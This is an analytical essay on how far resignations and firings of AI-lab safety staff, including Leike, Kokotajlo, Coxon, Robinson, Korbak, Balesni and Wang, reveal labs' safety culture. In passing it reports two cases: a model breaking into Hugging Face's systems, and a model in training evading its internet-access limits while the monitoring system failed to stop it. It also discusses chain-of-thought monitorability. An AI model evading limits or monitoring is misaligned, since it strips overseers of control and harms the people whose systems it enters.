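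Public warnings also attract attention. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 150 million a day later. He could not have counted on that many views when he wrote the post. The prospect of attention probably affects what leavers emphasise more than it affects whether they resign, since a warning about extinction will reach more people than a complaint about testing schedules.

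Loyalty to former colleagues has the opposite effect. In a passage that Constantin quotes, Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". Leavers who like their colleagues will tend to blame "culture" or "pressure" for problems that a less friendly critic would blame on a particular manager. This makes their accounts kinder but harder to check, because a reporter has no specific claim to investigate, such as whether a named executive overruled a testing team in March.

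Leavers who still hold shares in their old employer have a reason to hold back criticism, because it could lower the shares' value. If they criticize the company anyway, they are speaking against their own financial interest, unlike critics who have sold their shares. For the same reason, praise from shareholding staff who stay is weaker evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless Altman returned, many held equity that would be worth millions if the company kept growing as a commercial business.

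#### The complaint that critics speak only once rich

Readers of Robinson's essay immediately brought up money. 凤凰网 collected their reactions, many from the technology forum Hacker News. One reader wanted a rule requiring anyone who announces a resignation from an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. Another said the essay was by someone who had made enough money in AI to speak freely about it. Others thought it might be guerrilla marketing for OpenAI's share offering, since frightening descriptions of AI make it sound powerful.

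One defender replied that in America people without money don't dare to tell the truth, and that having to be rich before speaking doesn't make what you say false. This is correct, but a strong enough motive can still cancel the value of someone's testimony. If a person would have made the same complaint whether or not it was true, hearing it should not change anybody's mind. The motive cannot turn the testimony into evidence for the opposite view, though, and it has no effect on documents or incidents that the person points to.

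Being rich also doesn't in itself give a critic a motive to lie. Wealth removes a reason for silence, so it affects who speaks more than what they say. The proposed disclosure rule would mainly help by showing where a critic's money is now. Shares in the criticised company make criticism more credible, shares in a rival make it less so, and a large bank balance makes little difference. The marketing theory doesn't fully explain leavers' criticism either, because a leaver who still owns shares might gain by calling AI powerful, but would hardly gain by calling the company careless just before it sells shares to the public.

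### What giving up money shows

Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected that refusing would cost him his vested equity. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in June 2024 that the equity was worth about $1.7 million, and Kokotajlo had put it at about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not take the equity back, but that doesn't weaken the signal, which depends on how much he expected to lose when he decided.

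A grudge or a wish for attention does not easily explain Kokotajlo's refusal. The refusal shows that he was sincere, but not that he was right. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer may have been just as sincere as Kokotajlo.

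Knowing that a critic is sincere can add little to the chance that the criticism is right. In a made-up example, 70% of public critics are sincere. Sincere critics are right about their lab's safety culture 60% of the time, and insincere ones 30% of the time. A reader who knows nothing else about a critic should give the criticism a 51% chance of being right. Suppose the critic then turns down a fortune to speak, which 20% of sincere critics would do but only 1% of insincere ones. The chance that the critic is sincere rises from 70% to 98%, but the chance that the criticism is right rises only to 59%. No sacrifice could raise it above 60%, the rate at which sincere critics are right. To be more certain than that, the reader has to learn something about how good the critic's information was.

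A specific claim that others can check can show whether a leaver is reliable. Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India that used an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, then unreleased, without first getting approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it looked again and confirmed that the test had used the model and that the board had not approved it in advance. This is only one episode, and Microsoft ran the test, not OpenAI. But it is better evidence of Kokotajlo's reliability than his refusal to sign a non-disparagement agreement, because his claim could have turned out to be false.

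Coxon also gave up money by leaving. He told Axios that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would vest, and so had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Someone leaving out of boredom or for a better offer would nearly always have waited, so his timing is good evidence that he left out of conviction or for some other urgent reason. He also said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, so a rival's pay would not make up the loss.

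### Six complaints and what outsiders can check

The people behind the best-known public resignations since 2024 gave very different reasons for leaving. The table groups the resignations by whether the stated reason concerns culture, strategy, a specific decision or the leaver's own outlook on life.

| Leaver | Main complaint | Kind | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Products came before safety, and his team ran short of computing power | Culture and a specific decision | How much computing power the team asked for and got |
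| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | The company would not handle AGI responsibly and discouraged research on its risks | Culture | Safety headcount and the number of papers on AGI risk |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Living by one's values is hard, at work and elsewhere | Personal outlook, with a little culture | Almost nothing |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT will lead to manipulation | A specific decision | How the adverts work and whether the rules for them loosen |
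| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI's staff haven't absorbed the stakes, and Anthropic is racing | Culture at OpenAI, strategy at Anthropic | What staff believe, and how fast each lab trains stronger models |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Trial and error is too dangerous for this technology | Culture | Incident reports, launch schedules and the backgrounds of safety staff |

Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing is easier to test than his overall judgement. He told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Anyone can count OpenAI's papers on the subject before and after 2023, though a fall could also mean that the researchers who wrote them had left. He also said that people focused on AGI safety were "increasingly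 marginalized". OpenAI could point to a new safety committee and to the appointment of Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. Outsiders would have to learn from the safety staff whether those changes gave them more say over launches.

### Leike and the promised computing power

Leike's statement that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" is a judgement that nobody can check against a record. He also complained, more concretely, that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in the preceding months and "struggling for compute", as quoted in Salib's essay for Lawfare. In the original post, Leike wrote that the team was "sometimes" struggling, which is a little milder than the shortened quotation. He did not say that OpenAI had broken its promise to the team.

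A few days later, in May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work also said OpenAI had never delivered the computing power it had promised. The company's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for more, although the team's allocation had never come close to the promised 20%.

The promise was vague. In July 2023 OpenAI had said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. "To date" fixes the amount at 2023 levels, so if the company's computing power doubled within a year, the promised amount would be only 10% of the new total. The schedule is less clear. The team might have expected a fifth of those chips from the first day, while OpenAI might have meant that the team's use would add up to a fifth over four years, or about 5% a year. The promise could also mean that most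 of the computing power would come near the end. And since OpenAI had promised it to a problem and not to a team, the company might count work done outside the team.

Kahn's report makes the first reading hard to reconcile with what OpenAI did. Under the other readings, OpenAI could have been on schedule when it turned down a request in early 2024, at least until it dissolved the team ten months into the four-year period. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been Leike's own colleagues, so the report may partly repeat the same group's complaint. Even so, Leike's point about computing power has more support than anything else in his statement.

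The chip shortage Leike described is also relevant to safety culture. Chips were scarce throughout the industry, and a company with a hugely popular product probably disappointed many of its research teams, but most of those teams had no public promise of chips. When a lab turns down requests from a safety team after making it such a promise, it shows what it does when safety conflicts with other goals. An outsider would still want to know how often other research teams got what they asked for. If OpenAI refused all teams equally often, the episode shows that it made the promise carelessly. If it refused the safety team more often, Leike was right about its priorities as well as the shortage.

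Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do", but did not accept that safety had come second. Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he had a possible motive to criticise OpenAI, but that motive can't explain why other people told Kahn about refused requests.

### Sharma and Hitzig

Sharma and Hitzig resigned from different labs in the same week of February 2026. Reporters often mentioned them together, though their complaints had almost nothing in common. Future Humanism placed both in a "steady procession" of people who had decided they could no longer do the job of keeping AI safe.

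Sharma warned in his letter that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, at Anthropic and in society at large. He added that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, and said he hoped to study poetry. A reader with no prior view of Anthropic's safety culture should learn little about it from the letter. Sharma described no incident or decision, and although one could read his remarks about values and pressure as a hint that Anthropic had compromised on safety, anyone could say the same about almost any employer.

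Hitzig resigned on the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understood. She didn't object to all advertising. OpenAI had said it would label adverts and keep them from influencing answers, and she expected the first versions to follow those rules, but she feared the income would give the company a strong incentive to relax them later.

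That is a forecast, so readers can compare it with what happens. It would be supported if OpenAI started to let advertisers influence answers, and weakened if the rules survived several years of pressure for revenue. Her essay also criticised OpenAI more broadly, saying it seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. This criticism concerns culture, but she documented only the advertising decision.

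A count of safety resignations would include one from each lab that week. Neither statement has much information about how a lab responds when a tester finds something dangerous, and only Hitzig's includes anything an outsider could follow up.

### Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Reports differ on which day Coxon announced his resignation. Nolan dates the post to Monday, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) says it appeared late on Tuesday, and Fortune (2026) also gives Tuesday's date, 8 September.

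He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, but for different reasons. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the danger and were "locked in a race to get there first". According to The Next Web, he thought the safety work at both labs was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be deciding by themselves whether to build such systems.

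Coxon had worked on training models at both labs, so he was unusually well placed to compare their staff. But his judgement of OpenAI rests on impressions of what colleagues had taken to heart, which he formed before moving to Anthropic and which may have been out of date. An anonymous survey at both labs could test them. His point about Anthropic depends less on inside knowledge. As Nolan describes it, the theory behind the race is that no rival would be as responsible, so Anthropic has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely if it gets there first. People can accept every fact in Coxon's post and still disagree about that theory.

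This resignation was unusual because two people still at Anthropic backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more worried.

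Hubinger and Marks agreed with Coxon only in part. Coxon had written that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone before 2030. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that the belief is widespread, which they are in a good position to know, but a widespread belief can still be false. Hubinger also gave a later date than Coxon, about 2036. Neither of them endorsed the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. In the fuller text that Newport quotes, Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best", but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

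Marks's thread is similar. In an archived copy in The Code, he describes the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", as making AI systems good enough at alignment work to align their successors better than people can align today's models. He wrote that many staff at AI developers desperately wanted to slow down, and that he stayed because he hoped his work would make the worst outcomes less likely.

Hubinger and Marks were embarrassing Anthropic as it prepared to go public, which is a good reason to believe them about the mood inside the company. But they both work on alignment, and people tend to choose such work because they already think the danger is great. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing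 control of advanced AI. So Hubinger's estimate was high, but consistent with what many people outside the labs had said years earlier.

The exchange counts slightly in favour of Anthropic's safety culture. Senior staff spoke against the company's commercial interest under their own names, which people rarely do where they expect to be punished for it. But the exchange counts against the company's strategy, because employees who agree that there is no plan for the hardest part of the problem are still helping to reach that part sooner.

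### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson said more about culture than any of the others. According to 凤凰网's summary of his essay, he argued that Silicon Valley succeeds through extreme confidence, but that dangerous technology calls for humility.

Robinson's main argument is that iterative deployment, OpenAI's habit of fixing problems after release, practically guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures get bigger as the models do. If a company halved its failures but each did ten times as much damage, it would cause five times the harm. He then quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks before, as warning of a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, companies may not get a second attempt after the worst failure, so they need to get things nearly right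 the first time.

Defenders of gradual release usually argue that small failures reveal problems that no amount of planning would find. A lab that kept its models private until it thought them perfect might have its first serious failure with a much more powerful system. Even the nuclear industry learned a good deal from accidents, and the term "safety culture" came out of that experience. This defence works only while failures stay small enough to learn from, and Robinson complains that OpenAI can no longer count on that. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous the next models are.

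Robinson's chief example only weakly supports his argument about releasing products and patching them afterwards, because the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased. The incident is better evidence of how carefully OpenAI tests its models. Robinson also described a failure that occurred after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. A model in training got around limits on its internet access, and the monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down automatically as designed. OpenAI had reported this failure itself, so Robinson's account isn't the only source for it. It supports his view better than the first failure does, because it came soon after a repair and suggests that the company hadn't tested the repair thoroughly. Such mistakes aren't unique to OpenAI, since a configuration error at Anthropic switched off one of that company's safeguards.

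He also wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or managing risk in the financial system. This claim is unusually easy to test, because the company could weaken it by naming a few. Such colleagues might exist without his having met them, but he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, so he would probably have come across them if they had much influence on launches.

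He wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", a careful overall judgement that leaves room for people who believe less is needed. A week later he told NPR more bluntly that the "culture is broken" at the company, according to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. The written statement is the better guide to what he can support.

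OpenAI's reply did not dispute Robinson's facts. A spokesperson said the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, Constantin reported. The company also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of this describes repairs after a failure, which is the habit Robinson was criticising. OpenAI's decision that same week to shelve the launch of a new Astra model was a better answer, because the company's own safety tests had found a problem and it acted before release. Robinson had already left, so his account of a company sprinting from one launch to the next does not cover that decision.

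## How far to trust the reasons employers give

In January 2026 Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines, the start-up he cofounded with Mira Murati, for OpenAI, and the two companies gave different accounts of his departure. Murati told staff that the company had fired Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Fortune (2026) relayed both accounts, which Core Memory and Bloomberg had first reported.

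Murati had a reason to discourage others from following Zoph, since two more of the start-up's founding researchers were leaving with him, and OpenAI had a reason to defend a new hire. Both accounts could be true, because someone can break a rule and also be about to leave. But OpenAI evidently didn't treat a former employer's accusation as decisive, and outsiders needn't treat OpenAI's accusations against its own former employees as decisive either.

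### Why companies explain so little

Admitting that careful researchers left over safety makes it harder for a lab to hire more of them. California's SB 53 also makes it illegal to punish an employee for a protected report about safety, so a lab that had done so would have a strong reason to deny it. Since a lab that hadn't would deny it too, a denial alone does little to show whether the punishment happened.

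Employers also keep their explanations short for legal reasons. A dismissed employee may sue, and American courts can treat changes in an employer's explanation as a sign that the official reason was a pretext. A short, general statement is less likely to need changing. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. A company preparing to do so can be liable for misleading investors, so its lawyers check even routine statements.

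A company sometimes can't easily give a true explanation, even one that would help its case. If it publicly accuses a former employee of misconduct, it may have to prove the accusation in a defamation suit. Silence can also protect people other than the company's leaders, because the details might identify a colleague who complained or reveal somebody's health problems.

Vague explanations are therefore weak evidence either way. Suppose companies give a vague reason in 90% of cases where the truth would embarrass them, and in 75% of cases where it would embarrass only the leaver. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the company was hiding something about itself should raise that to about 55% after hearing a vague reason.

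General reassurance has much the same defect. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes the joint reply that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman posted after Jan Leike's criticism in May 2024. They wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". The leaders of a careful lab or a careless one could have written that, so it doesn't help readers decide which kind OpenAI was.

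An employer's past accuracy also matters. Documents contradicted Altman's account of the exit agreements, which is a reason to check what OpenAI says about other departures, although its later statements may still be true.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluator METR in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

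OpenAI said that day the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

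A week later the three published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company replied on 9 October with a memo to staff and a public post. In the post, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". ABC News reported that the company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but it didn't describe any of them.

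In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a separate answer for each person, and their three accounts are quite different.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the three wrote that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was working out its policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.

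Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception or other trouble. That works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. A company that gives up monitorability while others keep it may gain an advantage, so Balesni needed to talk to competing companies. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

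Wang's case doesn't involve an outside organisation. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting. Wang said she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. Her messages and the executive's appeared in one inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. According to the letter, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

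The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique that might make OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to win limits on such techniques. They also wrote that they had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the employees accuse OpenAI of firing them on pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI has repeatedly denied this.

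### Whether the three broke the rules

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the three wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". These statements could both be accurate, because a company may have a clear written rule against sending internal documents outside without approval but have long let researchers use their judgement. Researchers who follow the usual practice are then breaking the rule, and may be surprised when the company starts to enforce it.

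The letter doesn't rule this out. It flatly denies the leak to The Information, but on dealings with outsiders it says only that its writers don't "believe" they went beyond their mandates. Balesni acted on an "understanding" that senior people supported his work, which is different from having their written approval. People who had cleared every document with the legal department would probably have said so. But the company is still drafting the policy, so employees can hardly prove that they complied with it.

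Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him is also compatible with the company's public denial. If he sent METR something that OpenAI thought METR shouldn't have, the company could say it dismissed him over the information he shared and not over safety. Korbak could answer that deciding what an investigator needs to see is a safety question. The two sides may agree on what he sent but disagree about whether sending it was a safety matter.

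Wang's account is the easiest to check. An IT department normally keeps a record of requests, and her message to the executive would be timestamped. If her account is complete, one accidental click that she promptly reported looks like a very weak reason to dismiss her. OpenAI referred to several violations, which suggests that it would call her account incomplete, but it hasn't said what is missing. By 9 October neither side had published the policy or the messages, so outsiders can't judge any of the three with much confidence.

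### Whether OpenAI enforces the rules evenly

A real breach can still serve as a pretext. If many employees break a rule and the company usually ignores it, managers can enforce it only against people they want to dismiss. To judge whether this happened at OpenAI, an outsider would need to know how the company treated staff in sales, recruiting or product development who had been equally careless with information.

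Suppose 40 employees broke the same rule in one year, 10 of them on safety teams. If OpenAI had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance of all three being safety staff would be about 1 in 82. Such low odds don't prove that OpenAI targeted safety staff, because companies don't search for violations at random. After the article about Astra, anyone looking for the source would probably have begun with people who worked on monitorability. Korbak had investigated why monitorability had fallen in Astra-class models, and Balesni worked on it too. A leak inquiry could have cleared them of the leak but found that they had broken another rule. This is a guess about how the case began, but a company could end up dismissing only safety staff in this way without having set out to.

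Safety staff may also break information rules more often than others because their work requires them to talk to outsiders. Even-handed enforcement would then fall mostly on them. The remedy is a workable procedure for sharing information with evaluators, which the three asked OpenAI to write.

The dismissed employees' opinions alone can't explain the dismissals. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which gave its name to a petition for slowing AI development, but 394 OpenAI employees signed that petition and the company did not dismiss them all. It might still have wanted to make an example of a few of the most active, and only a comparison with similar cases would show whether it did.

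### What colleagues learned

How a dismissal affects the remaining staff depends on what they think happened. Staff who know that a colleague secretly sold documents to a competitor learn not to do the same. But if they know only that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs over "sensitive information", they have to guess which of their own habits could get them fired. The three wrote in the letter that everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

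Cautious employees who can't tell exactly what is forbidden will avoid anything that might be. One might wait for a lawyer to approve each answer to an evaluator, or leave out an awkward test result because nobody has explicitly asked for it. Each decision is reasonable for the employee, but together they could make an outside investigation slower and less informative, even if OpenAI's case against all three was sound.

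The nuclear safety panel of 1991 warned against discipline that leads staff to hide their mistakes. Wang says she reported hers within minutes. If her colleagues believe that, and believe the mistake contributed to her dismissal, the next person to open the wrong email will be tempted not to report it. This is true even if OpenAI had other grounds for dismissing her that it kept private, because her colleagues wouldn't know about them.

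The evidence that OpenAI's staff are afraid is weaker. It comes mainly from the three, who are defending their reputations and want the company to change course. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next", though she says the reason OpenAI gave her involved an email inbox. Forlini found that the argument was continuing inside the company, which suggests that some staff were still willing to argue. A confidential survey would be better evidence, as would a count of the concerns staff raised before and after October.

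OpenAI could reduce the damage without discussing anyone's case. Privacy law may prevent it from publishing a personnel file, but not from telling staff exactly what they may share with METR, who must approve it and what happens after an honest mistake. The three asked for such rules, and for the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access. The dismissals may do little lasting harm if OpenAI issues clear, workable rules. Leaving the rules vague makes fear more likely, which may suit managers who want fewer awkward conversations with outsiders.

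### Earlier dismissals

In an earlier case, The Information reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired two researchers for alleged leaking. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation. Neither report identified what the two were accused of leaking. Some people suspected factional revenge because Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Altman.

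Aschenbrenner gave his own version in a podcast interview that June, which the blogger thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had received a formal warning after sharing a memo about his security concerns with board members. He also said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing what he thought was sensitive. OpenAI later said that the concerns he had raised were not the reason for his dismissal.

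This case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men shared one or more documents with outsiders, both say they removed the sensitive parts, and OpenAI decided that both had broken its rules. The second case strengthens the suspicion of anyone who thinks OpenAI uses confidentiality against critics. But the first had shown OpenAI's staff two years earlier that removing the obvious secrets from a document might not be enough, which weakens the 2026 letter's claim that the norms had only just shifted. Less is publicly known about Izmailov's case, so it adds little to either argument.

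Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) covered Ryan Beiermeister among the departures of that February. According to the radio station KFGO's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI fired Beiermeister, a senior executive, after she opposed a plan to allow AI erotica in ChatGPT. The company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

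OpenAI's explanation in her case was an unusually specific accusation, which can in principle be tested. The most useful fact would be the date of the colleague's complaint. A complaint made before she objected to the erotica plan would be hard to explain as retaliation, while one made a week later would deserve more suspicion. But the colleague has a claim to privacy, so the public may never learn the date.

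| Dismissed | OpenAI's account | The employee's account | Evidence that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Leaking; his security concerns were not the reason | He shared a harmless document, and had annoyed the company with a security memo | The document, and how OpenAI treated others who shared similar ones |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | Sex discrimination | The charge is false | The date of the complaint and the findings of any inquiry |
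| Korbak, 2026 | Mishandling sensitive information | He was doing his job as the contact for METR | His messages to METR and the policy in force when he sent them |
| Balesni, 2026 | The same | Senior people knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details | Approvals from his managers |
| Wang, 2026 | The same | She opened one email by accident and reported it | IT records and the other alleged violations |

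Headlines often describe dismissed safety staff as fired "after" raising concerns. This is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems, and weaker than it would be for an accountant, because raising concerns is a large part of safety work. If 80% of a lab's safety staff objected to something last year, then about 80% of those it dismissed for unrelated reasons will have objected to something too.

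### Reorganisation as an explanation

Companies can also explain a departure as part of a reorganisation, which avoids accusing anybody. When Johannes Heidecke's exit as OpenAI's head of safety systems became public in July 2026, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president for research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. Stan pointed out that OpenAI had already put its safety organisation under a research leader once in the previous two years.

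Chen said safety work had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models much faster and "release cycles have come down greatly". Gizmodo's generous reading was that the industry is immature and the right place for safety checks keeps moving. The harsher reading is that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster, but Gizmodo acknowledged that no direct evidence supported it.

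Merging the teams could help, since safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model hear about problems earlier. But the executive responsible for safety then also has research goals to meet, and has to settle conflicts between safety and research before anyone higher up hears of them. Chen's remark is useful regardless of what it reveals about Heidecke, because in it the company itself reported shorter release cycles. These leave less time for testing unless the company adds testers or speeds up the tests.

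A month later the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. In a correction, Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the report and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added the denial but left the original article in place, noting that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

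The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI told both outlets that separate leaders handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times described a similar arrangement, which one can call either a team without its own head or the end of a team. The arrangement may not have been very new. An OpenAI spokesperson had already described the work as spread across several teams in April 2025, when an earlier head of Preparedness changed jobs.

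Constantin objected that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This matters because dangers can combine. A model might be just below the level of concern in both hacking and improving itself, and the combination could be worse than either specialist's report suggests. Jain could put the reports together, but she also had to run the rest of OpenAI's safety work. The reorganisation came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, but the timing doesn't settle the motive. A company might reorganise after such a failure either to fix its safety work or to make that work interfere less.

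An outsider can best judge whether the functions survived by looking at the work rather than the team's name. The reports published with new models would show whether OpenAI still runs the same dangerous-capability tests and gives testers as much time as before. It would also help to know whether the same people still run them, and which named person can hold back a launch because of the combined risk. OpenAI's decision in early October to shelve the Astra launch is good evidence that some of these functions still worked two months after the change, but it is only one decision, made under unusual public scrutiny.

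### Classifying exits from public signs

Management researchers face the same difficulty with chief executives, whom companies often describe as retiring or moving on when the board has pushed them out. In *A Database of CEO Turnover and Dismissal in S&P 1500 Firms, 2000–2018* (2021), Richard Gentry and three colleagues tried to make the guesswork consistent. They read the public record of each departure from large American companies and classified it, mainly as death, illness, dismissal for poor performance, dismissal for misconduct or a breach of policy, retirement, or a move to another job or venture. They took critical press coverage as a sign of dismissal and a warm send-off in which the executive also commented as a sign of retirement. In unclear cases, they looked at what the person did next.

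Daniel Schauber, who founded the executive-tracking service exechange, rates departures on a scale instead of sorting them into categories. His Push-out Score runs from 0 to 10 and is higher for departures that show more signs of pressure. It uses nine public signs, most of which outsiders could apply to at least some safety staff.

| Sign | Use for safety staff |
|---|---|
| Form of the announcement | Useful for leaders; labs rarely announce other departures |
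| Language of the announcement | Useful if the lab thanks some leavers and not others |
| Age | Little use, since few are near retirement |
| Time between announcement and exit | Very useful; a guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out |
| Length of service | Useful when compared with colleagues in similar jobs |
| Recent share price | No use for a lab without publicly traded shares; a recent safety incident could replace it |
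| Official reason | Weak, because vague reasons are so common |
| Circumstances | Useful, especially a reorganisation or a dispute |
| Succession | Useful for leaders; an interim successor suggests that the exit was unplanned |

Heidecke's exit would score at least moderately on these signs. It coincided with a reorganisation that put another executive above the safety teams, and OpenAI had only an interim replacement ready. But he had been at the company for about five years and head of safety systems for two, which is a natural time to leave. People may also choose to leave because a reorganisation has made their job less attractive.

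The score measures whether somebody was pushed out, not why. Korbak, Wang and Balesni would all score 10, but both sides already agree that OpenAI dismissed them. Gentry's categories do cover the reason, but the obvious one for these three is dismissal for a breach of policy, and choosing it would accept OpenAI's side of an unresolved dispute. A database of safety departures would need separate columns for the employer's reason, the leaver's reason and any documents that support either. Two people should fill it in independently, ideally without knowing which lab each case came from. They should return to it after a year or two, when leavers have often said more and court cases may have made documents public.

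## What departures have predicted in other industries

Economists can test whether departures from American company boards came before trouble, because the departures become public, as do accounting scandals, lawsuits and bad takeovers. Nobody can yet do this for safety departures from AI labs, because the labs are young and outsiders have few outcomes to compare.

### Directors who leave before bad news

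*Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) covered 16,497 independent directors (outsiders who are not company executives) at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010, and 7,154 departures. Because companies seldom explain why a director has left, the study used a model to predict departures. Directors of 70 or over were about three times as likely to leave in a given year as younger ones. Those with a poor attendance record were more than twice as likely to leave, and those who had just joined another board were 21% more likely. About 30% of departures were classed as surprises, meaning that the model had given the director more than a 75% chance of staying another year.

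When all departures were counted together, a company that had lost a director was no more likely than any other to have a bad event in the following 12 months, but surprise departures did predict bad events. Profits relative to assets tended to fall after departures in general, compared with similar companies, but the surprise departures accounted for that decline.

| Event in the next 12 months | How common overall | Added after a surprise departure | Relative increase |
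|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts corrected because of irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points | 25% |
| Lawsuit alleging securities fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points | 24% |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points | 9% |
| Any of these, or a poor acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 points | 16% |

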